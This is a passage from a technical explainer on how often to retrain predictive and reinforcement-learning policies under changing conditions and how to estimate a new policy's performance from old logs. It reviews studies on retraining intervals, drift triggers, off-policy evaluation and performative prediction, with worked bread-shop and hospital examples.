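Finally, the new policy is trained with different data and random numbers from the policies tested, so it could behave differently. In Zernikov's study, the loss of reward in 2022 was 1.905 with one seed and 3.199 with another. But the owner can inspect the new policy before using it. Zernikov compressed the policies into short formulas, and most of them reduce the Black-Scholes delta in a similar way. The formula for 2019, for example, subtracts about 0.06 when the index's forward price equals the option's strike price. If a new policy adds to the delta in ordinary conditions, its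 predecessors' record no longer applies to it, and the owner should keep the old policy or the benchmark until someone has found out why.

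## When retraining helps and how often to do it

Each retraining replaces a policy whose behaviour the owner has seen with one that nobody has used yet. Owners accept this because of an argument that can fail at each step. It holds that the world changes, that recent data describe it better than old data, that a policy trained on recent data should therefore do better, and that more frequent retraining should therefore give better results. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, notes that forecasters commonly update their models whenever new observations arrive, on the assumption that this keeps the models accurate.

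### Where the argument breaks down

Retraining may achieve little if the process has not changed in a way that matters. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, compare two records of internet traffic. One changes markedly after the training period, and a detector of unusual traffic would raise many false alarms unless someone updated it. The other hardly changes, so retraining would cost money for little benefit. Even a clear change in the inputs may not hurt performance. Dasari examined 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset and found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly by the second half, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse.

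Recent data can also describe conditions that are about to end. Suppose mean demand at the bread shop alternates monthly between 10 and 20 loaves. If the shop refits its forecast every month to the previous month's sales, the forecast is always wrong by 10 loaves, while a frozen forecast of 15 is wrong by only 5.

Another problem is that the policy may have influenced the data. Suppose fuller shelves attract more customers, so that mean demand is 4 + 0.75 × the forecast. Starting from a forecast of 12, successive retrainings give 13, then 13.75, and approach 16, where the forecast equals mean demand. If customers react more strongly and mean demand is 1.25 × the forecast − 4, the two are still equal at 16, but a forecast of 17 leads to 17.25 and then 17.56, so each retraining moves the forecast further from 16.

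Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse this kind of feedback in a world that is also changing for outside reasons. In their model, a share α of the data comes from a source that the deployed model cannot affect. For squared error, each retraining multiplies the distance from the point of agreement by at most

(1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how strongly the rest of the data respond to the model. Retraining converges if this factor is below one. In the second bread example ε is 1.25, but if half of demand came from customers who ignore the shelves, the factor would be 0.625 and retraining would work again.

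Outside changes move the point of agreement. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss from repeated retraining is at most proportional to the model's initial distance from that point plus the point's total movement. The guarantee is therefore useful when outside conditions change slowly, but it weakens as they change faster. It also compares the model only with the point of agreement, which may not be the best choice. A shop whose forecast and demand agree at 16 loaves might earn more by ordering 20 and attracting extra customers.

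*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies models that strongly influence their data. In a least-squares setting, it finds that repeated retraining picks out factors in the outcomes that do not depend on the model, even when those factors are weak. Like Lee and Zrnic's work, it concerns predictors.

### Frozen, periodic and triggered versions of one learner

To measure the effect of retraining, a tester can run three versions of a learner on the same stream of data: a frozen version, a periodic version that retrains on a fixed schedule, and a triggered version that retrains when a monitor raises an alarm. All three need the same starting model and equally careful tuning on data from before the test. Labels and new models should also arrive with realistic delays.

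The number of retrainings matters too. If the triggered version retrains nine times and the periodic version 60 times, any difference between them could reflect the number of updates as well as their timing. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, handled this well in a test on 120,000 flights, in which a classifier predicted which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. An algorithm called LinUCB decided when to update the classifier, learning from the results of earlier decisions. Valli V and Ji compared it with several rules, including a fixed schedule with about the same number of updates, roughly nine. Every version used the same classifier and update step, and they fixed all settings before the final comparison. They also repeated the LinUCB test with labels delayed by up to ten batches.

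The results are much less useful than the design. LinUCB's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.207, compared with 0.172 for updating every ten batches. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so labelling every flight as late would score about 0.30. LinUCB's balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5, was 0.506, and the ten-batch schedule's was 0.509. The frozen version scored exactly zero, although a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, so the comparison apparently lacks a working frozen baseline.

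*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested all three versions in 400 experiments on distinguishing families of Android malware. Triggered retraining was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch, with fewer retrainings. However, each batch had 50 samples of the changing family, the first 30 for training and the last 20 for testing. A new model was therefore used immediately, on samples from the same batch it had just been trained on.

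Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned each model on the test samples of its own batch. This probably exaggerates the benefit of retraining, because the periodic version had a model tuned to each batch while the frozen version had one tuned only to the first, although they argue that the procedure treats the three versions alike. But they tried at least 100 settings for each drift detector on the same data, which favours triggered retraining. The study shows that a trigger can reduce the number of retrainings, but not how much accuracy a user would lose in practice.

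### Retail forecasts with ten retraining intervals

Zanotti tested ten forecasting models on two collections of retail sales. M5 contains daily sales at Walmart stores, and VN1 contains weekly sales by 46 mostly online retailers. Five of the models were neural networks, and five used older methods such as regression and decision trees. Zanotti trained each model on all the products in a collection at once, with an expanding window. He compared ten retraining intervals, from weekly to no retraining during a test year, and identified the interval that gave the most accurate forecasts for each product.

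| | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 28,298 | 15,053 |
| How far ahead the models forecast | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Best interval for point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
| Best interval for probabilistic forecasts | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For point forecasts, which give a single number, the retraining interval hardly mattered. Never retraining raised the error by less than 5% for most models. On M5, the differences between intervals were not statistically significant. On VN1, retraining less often than every week significantly improved accuracy.

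Probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of quantiles, lost accuracy faster as the retraining interval grew. On M5, their error rose steadily with the interval, by up to 5 or 6%, though the increase was not significant for intervals of up to a month or two. On VN1, they improved until the interval reached about four weeks and then got worse.

A forecast of the mean can stay accurate while the distribution around it changes. Suppose the shop's mean demand stays at 16 loaves, but its standard deviation rises from 3 to 6. With normally distributed demand and the same costs as before, the best order rises from about 18 loaves to about 20. A shop that still orders 18 pays $8.10 a day on average, compared with $7.63 for an order of 20. An owner who chose the retraining interval by point accuracy would have no reason to update, because the forecast of the mean would still be perfect. The need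 to retrain could be missed in the same way if a policy's average result holds steady while its worst outcomes get worse.

The best intervals are less certain than the general pattern because Zanotti picked them with hindsight, using the test year. If all ten intervals were equally good, chance would still make one of them the best for each product, and the median best interval on VN1 would be between 6 and 8 weeks, close to the reported 8 to 10 weeks. On M5, chance alone would put the median between 60 and 90 days, so the shorter intervals reported there are better evidence that retraining helped.

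Zanotti also assumes that demand is fairly stable, and M5 ends in 2016. The results therefore provide little evidence about a shock like the one that disrupted Instacart's predictions in March 2020. Zanotti did not test triggered retraining or retune the models at each update.

In a follow-up, Zanotti measured how much forecasts for the same date change as new data arrive, and added daily series from M4, a collection that covers finance, industry and other fields. Less frequent retraining made most point forecasts more stable. For probabilistic forecasts, Zanotti measured change with the quantile loss, using the previous forecast in place of the actual outcome. By this measure, stability on daily data was about the same at almost every retraining interval, while on weekly data some models became more stable with less retraining.

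The follow-up also tested exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two older methods that fit a separate model to each series. With less retraining, their forecasts became more stable but less accurate. Zanotti suggests that models trained on many series are less sensitive to updates because they share information between series. He recommends retraining them every 21 to 30 days on daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks on weekly data. Stability is useful to a shop that commits to orders early, but it is not a goal in itself, since a forecast that never changes can still be badly wrong.

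### Balancing ageing against the cost of retraining

Zanotti found that retraining monthly instead of weekly often reduced computing time by about 75%. For a retailer the size of Walmart, Zanotti estimates that forecasts on daily data would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. Whether such a saving is worthwhile depends on how quickly results deteriorate.

Suppose a policy's daily cost rises by c dollars for each day since its last training, and each retraining costs R dollars. With T days between retrainings, the average daily cost of ageing and retraining is

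cT/2 + R/T,

which is smallest at T = √(2R/c). If c is $0.02 and R is $9, the best interval is 30 days and the average cost is $0.60 a day. An interval of 15 or 60 days would cost $0.75, so the owner doesn't need to find the exact optimum. If each retraining costs four times as much, the best interval doubles.

The same formula covers occasional abrupt changes if c is the daily chance of a change multiplied by the extra daily cost until the next retraining. This assumes that one retraining fully repairs the policy, which is optimistic when there is little data from the new regime. The owner can estimate c by keeping old policies running in a replay, as Zernikov did with the frozen hedging policies. R should include the work of checking each new policy as well as computing time.

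### Classifiers with a limited number of retrainings

Dasari's study used much larger changes than the retail data contained. It compared the frozen version, a periodic schedule and two triggers in 3,933 runs. One trigger retrained the model when its error rate over the last 200 records exceeded a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a drift detector, to monitor the model's errors. Each stream allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the simulated streams, the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through, either abruptly, gradually over 1,000 steps, or back and forth every 1,000 steps.

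In half of the study, the model also adjusted slightly after every record, and the choice of retraining schedule made no practical difference. None of 54 comparisons showed both a gap of more than two percentage points and at least a moderate standardised effect. On the simulated streams, accuracy after the change was about 77% with each of the three schedules and with no scheduled retraining.

This is not evidence that old models stay accurate, because a model that learns from every record is already updating as often as possible, which leaves little for full retraining to add. When Dasari switched off these small updates, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a practical difference. The table gives accuracy after the change on the simulated streams.

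| Type of change | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining clearly beat both triggers under abrupt and gradual change. Under recurring change it did worse than both, probably because a fixed schedule coincides with the switches only by chance, while a trigger responds after each one. The gap of 4.1 points between the error threshold and the periodic schedule was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

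The triggers mostly failed because they used their retraining budgets badly. The error threshold used between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before anything had changed, and with fast deployment it often had none left afterwards. With slower deployment, its accuracy after an abrupt change was 71.7% rather than 49.3%, because no new retraining could start while another was under way, which saved part of the budget for later. ADWIN, however, used only 30% of its budget under gradual change, because errors rose too slowly to produce a clear contrast.

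The threshold in the simulated streams was 27%, which is 3.2 points above the normal error rate of 23.8% that Dasari measured. Over 200 independent records, chance alone gives the measured error rate a standard deviation of about 3 points, so this threshold will raise many false alarms, even though it looked acceptable in Dasari's calibration. The result is strong evidence against this trigger under a strict budget, but weaker evidence against triggers in general. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested alarms with a different detector and no such budget, and those alarms did better against a fixed schedule.

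A trigger's performance also depends on what it monitors. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a trigger that monitors only the inputs. On simulated, financial and web-traffic data, it performed almost as well as daily retraining with a small fraction of the updates. It did much worse on heartbeat recordings, because the relation between the signals and their labels changed without a matching change in the signals overall. A trigger that monitors errors could detect such a change, but only once labels arrive. Realistic label delays would therefore weaken both of Dasari's triggers and slow the small updates after every record.

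The learner was a simple linear classifier, for which a small update and a full retraining adjust the same few coefficients. Dasari warns that deep networks may behave differently, so a company using one cannot assume that small updates can replace full retraining.

### A trading agent that did worse after retraining

Wang and Zhang tested policies directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (written in 2021, posted online in 2026). They trained five reinforcement-learning algorithms on the stock prices of 20 large US companies from 2000 to 2018, then had the resulting agents trade in 2019 and 2020. They compared agents trained once with agents retrained before each successive slice of those two years, using an expanding window. Each cell gives the result without retraining, then with it.

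| Algorithm | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20.5%, 29.8% | 0.82, 0.99 | 31.1%, 33.5% |
| PPO | 27.9%, 32.2% | 1.09, 1.30 | 25.3%, 22.8% |
| DDPG | 55.5%, 29.8% | 1.38, 1.09 | 33.5%, 33.5% |
| TD3 | 42.0%, 41.9% | 1.37, 1.27 | 25.2%, 28.7% |
| SAC | 39.0%, 40.4% | 1.33, 1.28 | 24.2%, 23.2% |

The annual return of DDPG, the best agent, was almost 50% lower when it was retrained than when it was trained once. This comparison does not establish that retraining caused the difference, because the two versions differed in tuning as well as in the age of their data. Wang and Zhang tuned the once-trained agent individually, and say that they found it hard to choose settings that suited every retraining.

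Luck in training could also explain much of the gap. Wang and Zhang do not report how results varied between runs. If, for example, the annual return had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between random seeds, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, and a gap of 26 would not be unusual. A fair test would give both versions the same tuning procedure and run each with many seeds.

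The results for the other agents are also inconclusive. Retraining raised the annual return of three of them and left TD3's almost unchanged, but it raised the Sharpe ratio of only two. All five pairs traded the same shares through the same two years, which included the crash of early 2020. The choice of companies also relied on hindsight, which probably inflates the results of every version. Oddly, the retrained A2C and DDPG agents had annual returns within 0.01 percentage points of each other and the same maximum drawdown, but different Sharpe ratios. Daily returns would help show whether this is a coincidence or an error.

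Even so, the difficulty with DDPG points to a drawback of retraining. An owner can spend weeks tuning one policy, but a procedure that retrains every month has to produce a good policy each time without that attention. If each training run had a one in ten chance of producing a bad policy, twelve independent retrainings would have a 72% chance of producing at least one. The owner can reduce this risk by training several candidates and keeping the old policy unless a new one does better on recent validation data.

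### Why pausing updates can help in theory

Continuous updating may not be best even when computing is free and training is reliable. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a recommendation system that expects a user's taste to change by a certain date but doesn't know exactly when. The system performs worse before the change if it shifts its recommendations too quickly, and worse after the change if it shifts them too slowly.

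They divide time into intervals. At the start of each interval, the agent forecasts how valuable each action will be at the start of the next. It uses that forecast to improve its policy for G seconds, then leaves the policy unchanged for N seconds. They measure performance by dynamic regret, the total shortfall from the best policy at each moment.

They prove an upper limit on this regret with three parts. One comes from forecasting errors, and their bound on it does not depend on how the agent divides its time. The part that comes from incomplete learning is

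C/r + (N × C − C/r) × (1 − r)^G,

where r is the speed of learning and C a constant. More updating reduces it. The third part comes from change in the environment. It adds up, second by second, how much the environment has changed since the current phase began, and the count restarts when the agent switches from updating to pausing.

Suppose the interval is six seconds, C = 1, r = 0.5, and the environment changes by 0.1 every second. If we set the remaining constants to one and leave out the forecasting part, the limit is as follows.

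| Seconds of updating | Seconds of pause | Incomplete learning | Environmental change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.97 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.60 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

Without a pause, the accumulated change over the six seconds is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a total of 1.5. Restarting the count after four seconds gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A two-second pause therefore lowers the limit, but a longer one leaves too little time to learn. In an environment that never changes, the third part is zero and updating throughout is best.

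This result gives only an upper limit on regret, so the actual regret could be lower without a pause even where the limit is higher. The benefit in the table comes entirely from restarting the count of change. The proof assumes that the agent completes one episode per second, that the length of each interval is fixed, and that accumulated change grows no faster than exponentially within an interval.

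Lee and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated robots whose rewards changed over time. Their forecasting agent did not always earn the highest average reward when it updated throughout each interval. In most settings it also beat a standard agent that updated continuously, but that comparison combines the effects of forecasting and pausing, so only the runs that vary the forecasting agent's pause test the theory. In both the theory and the experiments, learning resumes from the same policy after each pause, so a company choosing between weekly and monthly retraining from scratch cannot take its interval from this result.

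## Estimating how a policy will do in the next period

Before replacing an old policy with a retrained one, the owner wants to know how the new policy will do in the next period, but all the records come from the old policy. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. Its difficulty depends on whether the records show what the new policy's actions would have led to and how much the environment will change.

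### When a replay is enough

A small trader can test a new policy on past prices, because small orders would hardly have changed them. If a share rose by 2% on a day when the old policy held only cash, the trader still knows that a policy holding the share would have gained 2%.

A recommendation system's records contain much less, because they include the reward only for the chosen action. Suppose the bread shop has an app that shows each visitor either a loaf or a cake. If it shows the loaf, nobody learns whether the visitor would have bought the cake. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) study logs of this kind in *When People Change their Mind*. Similarly, a hospital sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not to the alternatives. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) points out that a tester cannot directly simulate a new policy on such data.

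### Importance weighting

Suppose the app picks an item at random, with fixed probabilities, and the new policy would reverse those probabilities.

| | Loaf | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the old policy shows it | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the new policy shows it | 20% | 80% |
| Visits in the log | 80 | 20 |
| Purchases in the log | 8 | 6 |
| Weight of each visit (new chance / old chance) | 0.25 | 4 |
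| Weighted purchases | 2 | 24 |

Under the old policy, 14% of visits led to a purchase. Weighting each visit gives an estimate of 26% for the new policy. Calculating directly from the purchase rates of 10% and 30% gives the same result: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

The method works because the old policy's probabilities cancel. If π₀(a) is the old policy's chance of action a, π(a) the new policy's chance and r(a) the average reward, the expected weighted reward is

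Σ π₀(a) × [π(a)/π₀(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a),

which is the new policy's average reward. The tester needs to know the old probabilities, and every action that the new policy might take must have had some chance under the old one. If the app had always shown the loaf, no weighting could reveal how well the cake sells.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. In the example, six cake purchases account for 24 of the 26 weighted purchases, and one more cake sale would have raised the estimate by four percentage points. The standard error is about 9.5 points, compared with 4.4 if the shop had tried the new policy on 100 visitors. Part of the noise comes from chance variation in how often each action appears in the log. If 30 visitors had seen the cake instead of 20, with the same purchase rates, the estimate would have been 37.8%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits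 would have lowered that estimate to 27.5%, but it introduces a small bias.

*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that importance weighting has had little impact on recommendation systems in production. One problem is that companies usually search for the policy with the best estimate, which favours rare actions that happened to succeed. If the old policy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing an item on each visit, and in 1,000 logged visits two people saw it and both bought it, the estimated purchase rate for always showing it is 200%.

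The noise is far worse for sequences of decisions, because a sequence's weight is the product of the ratios for each decision. Over ten visits by one customer, ten cakes in a row would have a weight of about a million, but the old policy would produce that sequence only once in ten million. By the usual approximation, a million logged sequences would give an estimate about as precise as eight sequences collected with the new policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when outcomes may depend on the whole history, even the lowest variance any estimator can achieve can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

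An owner may therefore prefer a cautious lower limit to a single estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of calculating a 95% lower limit on simulated data with a heavy upper tail like that of weighted rewards. The method with a full guarantee was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was much too cautious for a 95% limit. A bootstrap limit, which has no such guarantee, was wrong about 5% of the time at every sample size from 20 to 2,000.

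### Weighting recent records

These estimates describe the average conditions in the log. Jagerman and colleagues assume that a policy's value changes by at most k per time step, with one record per step. After t steps, the bias of the ordinary estimate can be as large as k(t − 1)/2, so it may grow as the log gets longer. They propose using either a sliding window or exponential decay. A sliding window averages the weighted rewards over only the last τ steps. Exponential decay multiplies a record's weight by α, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of its age.

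| | Largest possible bias | Variance, relative to one record |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | k(τ − 1)/2 | 1/τ |
| Exponential decay | kα/(1 − α) | (1 − α)/(1 + α) |

With α = 0.9, the bias is at most 9k and the variance is 1/19. A window of 19 steps gives the same bias bound and variance. By these measures, the two methods are equivalent whenever τ = (1 + α)/(1 − α), and in both, reducing the error from drift increases the error from noise.

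Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, warn that the bias of a sliding window can make its confidence intervals invalid. They use old records only to predict rewards, then correct the predictions with current records. Suppose last month's log predicts purchase rates of 10% for loaves and 30% for cakes, which gives 26% for the new policy. This month, 8 of 80 visitors bought the loaf, as predicted, but only 4 of 20 bought the cake, instead of 6. Each missing cake sale has a weight of 4, so over 100 visitors the two missing sales lower the estimate by 8 percentage points, to 18%. Poor predictions make this estimate noisier but not biased. Liu and colleagues also rescale the predictions to fit the current data, which adds a bias that vanishes in large samples. In their recommendation experiments,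 the intervals were valid and tighter than those from sliding windows. The method needs records from the current period, and they assume that the dates of all changes are known.

An accurate estimate of a policy's value this month can still be a wrong estimate of its value next month. Here are two policies' values in four past months, with a fifth month that continues both trends.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (next) |
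|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling policy | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Rising policy | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |

Windows and exponential decay both compute averages with nonnegative weights. Any such average favours the falling policy because it was ahead in all four months, even though the rising policy will be better next month.

### Forecasting from a trend

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast a policy's value with a method called Prognosticator. It estimates by importance weighting how the policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates over time, and extends the curve into the future. If the curve is a straight line through four months, the forecast for month 5 is

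−0.5 × month 1 + 0 × month 2 + 0.5 × month 3 + 1 × month 4.

This gives 22 for the falling policy and 24 for the rising one. The negative weight allows the forecast to go beyond the range of past values. If the monthly estimates are equally noisy, the forecast has six times the variance of a plain four-month average, so it is worth using only when the trend is fairly strong.

Prognosticator assumes that only outside causes change the environment, that every policy's performance changes smoothly, and that the noise is not correlated over time. It searches for the policy with the best forecast, and the experiments tested this search rather than the accuracy of the forecasts. The three simulated tasks were choosing insulin doses for a diabetic patient whose body slowly alternates between two known states, recommending items whose appeal varies with the seasons, and reaching a moving target.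 One of the two rival methods updated the policy on the newest data alone, and the other used all past data equally.

In the recommendation task, all methods did about equally well when nothing changed. As the changes became faster, the other two methods quickly got worse, while Prognosticator declined less. The insulin task has a continuous range of doses, which makes importance weights very noisy. The plain version of Prognosticator did about as well there as training on all past data, and only a version that gave more influence to episodes typical of the new policy had a clear advantage. The comparison reports each algorithm's best result among 2,000 settings, but an owner could not know the best setting in advance. Two of the tasks also change in cycles, which suits Prognosticator because it fits wave-shaped curves.

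### Matching next month to similar past periods

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, replace the trend with a search for similar dates. To estimate how the app will do next Saturday, their estimator, OPFV, gives extra weight to past Saturdays. If the log covers all days equally, records from Saturdays get a weight of 7 and those from other days a weight of zero, on top of the usual importance weight. A reward model f fills in what the day of the week does not explain. In full, the estimate for a future time t′ is the average over all records of

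s × w × (r − f(x, t, a)) + Σ π(a′ | x, t′) × f(x, t′, a′),

where x is what the app knew about the visitor, t the time of the visit, a the item shown, r the reward, w the importance weight and s the weight for a matching date. The sum runs over all items a′ that the new policy might show.

The old policy must have had some chance of taking each action that the new one might take, and the log must contain matching dates. The estimate is then unbiased if the model correctly predicts any differences in reward between matching dates. Finer matches, such as Saturdays in December, make the dates more alike but leave fewer records. Shimizu and colleagues choose the matching rule from the data by minimising the estimated sum of squared bias and variance.

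The simulation used to test OPFV logs 1,000 decisions in Year 1 and estimates a new policy's value in each of eight seasons of Year 2. Half of the expected reward depends on the season and the other half on the exact time. OPFV's estimates stayed close to the true value through the year, while Prognosticator's were far off in some seasons. When the season accounted for 20% or less of the reward, all methods were about equally accurate. The test favors OPFV because the seasonal effects are the same in both years. With only one year of real data, nobody could tell whether an effect was seasonal or happened only once.

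Shimizu and colleagues also trained policies on a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou and evaluated them on the following month. Over ten runs, the average value was 1.67 for policies trained with OPFV (standard deviation 0.63), 1.48 for a method that simply predicts rewards (0.31) and 1.39 for Prognosticator (0.59). OPFV's lead of 0.19 over reward prediction is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.22 if the runs are independent. The values are off-policy estimates, since nobody deployed the policies.

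### What an abrupt break does

Suppose a policy's value is 20 a month through month 4 and 10 a month from month 5. The table compares forecasts for each month based on the previous four months.

| Month | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four-month average | 20 | 17.5 | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Straight-line trend | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Neither method predicts the break. The average then adjusts slowly. The trend happens to be right for month 6, but it extends the drop into a continuing decline and is too low for the next two months, so an owner might discard a good policy in month 7. Shimizu and colleagues describe Prognosticator as a method for abrupt changes, but the 2020 paper explicitly excludes such changes.

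Matching dates can be even worse after a break. If the office across from the bread shop closed in June, an estimate for December based on last December uses data from when the office workers were still there. The reward model can correct this only if it has learned the effect of the closure from the records since June. A short window of recent data would probably do better, although it would miss the Christmas trade.

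### Estimating the whole distribution

Importance weighting can also estimate how often each level of outcome would occur. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the distribution function of a new policy's outcomes as

F(z) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of all episodes with outcomes at or below z).

The mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR can all be computed from F. Suppose a hospital gives a standard drug to 80% of patients at random and a strong drug to the other 20%, and a new policy would reverse these shares. The standard drug always improves a patient's health score by 1. The strong drug improves it by 3 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 10 for the other 10%. In a typical log of 100 patients, two have the bad reaction. Each has a weight of 4, so the new policy's estimated risk of a bad reaction is 8% and its estimated CVaR for the worst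 5% of patients is −10, which both match the true values.

However, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 patients on the strong drug has the bad reaction. The estimated CVaR is then +1, and the new policy looks better than the old one in every respect. If the hospital had tried the new policy itself on 100 patients, the chance of seeing no bad reaction would have been about 0.02%. Off-policy estimates are weakest in the tail because the old policy may rarely have taken the actions that lead to those outcomes.

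Confidence limits show how large this uncertainty is. The 2021 method, UnO, calculates an interval for F at several levels and joins them into a band, which is possible because a distribution function never decreases. The worst distribution that fits in the band gives a limit for any chosen measure, and all these limits hold simultaneously with the stated probability. In simulations, limits for the variance and CVaR needed more data to become tight than limits for the median. UnO's estimate of F can exceed 1, even though F is a probability. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes the usual remedy, dividing by the sum of the weights.

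One of UnO's two extensions for changing environments handles gradual change by forecasting each point of F from its past trend, much as Prognosticator forecasts the mean. In a simulated recommendation task with 1,000 past episodes, limits computed without accounting for change did not contain the true distribution of the next episode once the environment began to shift. The limits based on forecasts were more accurate and widened as the changes became faster.

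For an abrupt break, the owner must assume that F will change by at most ε at any point, and the method widens the band by ε. The wider band gives little protection in the tail. With ε = 0.05, it allows 5% of outcomes to be the worst possible one, so the lower limit for the worst-5% CVaR is the worst possible outcome.

Later methods reduce the noise. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) combines importance weighting with a model of the outcomes and reports lower errors than weighting alone on benchmark problems. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method can estimate the full distribution from the same amount of data that conventional methods need to estimate the mean. But no method can recover a rare disaster from a log that contains no trace of it. If the tester can collect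 new data on separate parts of a process, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to concentrate a fixed amount of sampling on the parts that matter most for CVaR.

### When the policy changes its own environment

The methods so far assume that the environment would have changed in the same way under either policy. This is false for the running and walking robot. Suppose running earns 10 points a day and walking 8, and each run lowers all later earnings by 1%. The old policy had the robot run on a random tenth of days, so after 100 days it earns about 10% less from either running or walking. The table gives average daily points for two new policies over the next 100 days.

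| | Run every day | Walk every day |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the average past results of each action | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Estimate that continues the past decline | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| What would actually happen | 5.7 | 7.2 |

Running earns a fifth less than walking, but a replayed backtest would show it earning about a quarter more. The trend forecast is wrong in the same way because it extrapolates from the slow wear of a robot that mostly walked.

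Chandak and colleagues (2023) correct for this by weighting twice. Their method, OPEN, estimates how tomorrow's performance depends on today's if the new policy acts on both days. To evaluate running the robot every day, it uses pairs of consecutive days on which the robot ran, and so estimates that earnings fall by 1% a day instead of 1% every ten days. If the robot ran on one day in ten, 100 days would contain only about one such pair. The paper's illustration uses 2,000 past episodes.

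The past performance estimates that OPEN uses are noisy, and noise in the input of a regression pulls the estimated slope towards zero, which would make a real decline hard to see. OPEN therefore first predicts each estimate from the one before it, and uses the smoother prediction as the input. Its central assumption is that the way the environment changes stays fixed, and that a policy's recent performance contains enough information to predict the next change. A motor that breaks without warning after its thousandth run would violate this assumption.

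Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated tasks, running 30 trials at each speed of change: the robot, a car whose engine wears out, the diabetic patient, and air ambulances that slow down with use while the number of emergencies varies. A standard estimator that ignores change became more biased as change sped up. Prognosticator did better, and OPEN did best, even for the diabetic patient, whose body changes regardless of the treatment. OPEN's estimates were sometimes still very noisy when change was rapid.

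### When retraining settles at the wrong point

Feedback of this kind can also mislead an owner who retrains regularly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces.

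In the earlier bread shop example, fuller shelves attract customers, mean demand is 4 + 0.75 × the order, and retraining settles at 16 loaves. With the usual $3 profit per loaf sold and $1 cost per unsold loaf, and ignoring random variation, the shop now earns $48 a day. If it replays its records with an order of 20, it finds 16 sales and four unsold loaves, for a profit of $44. But an order of 20 would actually raise demand to 19 and profit to $56. The backtest shows a loss of $4 a day for a change that would gain $8, and each retraining keeps the order at 16.

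Stable and optimal models can differ even if the owner only wants accurate predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which could equally describe a website that predicts whether people will finish a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose there are two kinds of video, with predicted completion rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. Because of the promotion, the actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25, where the predictions are exactly right and the mean squared error is 0.1875. With θ = 1/3 the predictions are too extreme, but the error is only 0.1833, because the stronger promotion makes people's behaviour easier to predict. A replay on data collected at θ = 0.25 would put the error of the better model at 0.1944 and reject it. (Whether a website should improve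 its accuracy by steering its viewers is another matter.)

Retraining converges if the feedback is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss function, stable and optimal models are then close together, at a distance that depends on the strength of the feedback. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these examples, retraining still converges to that model.

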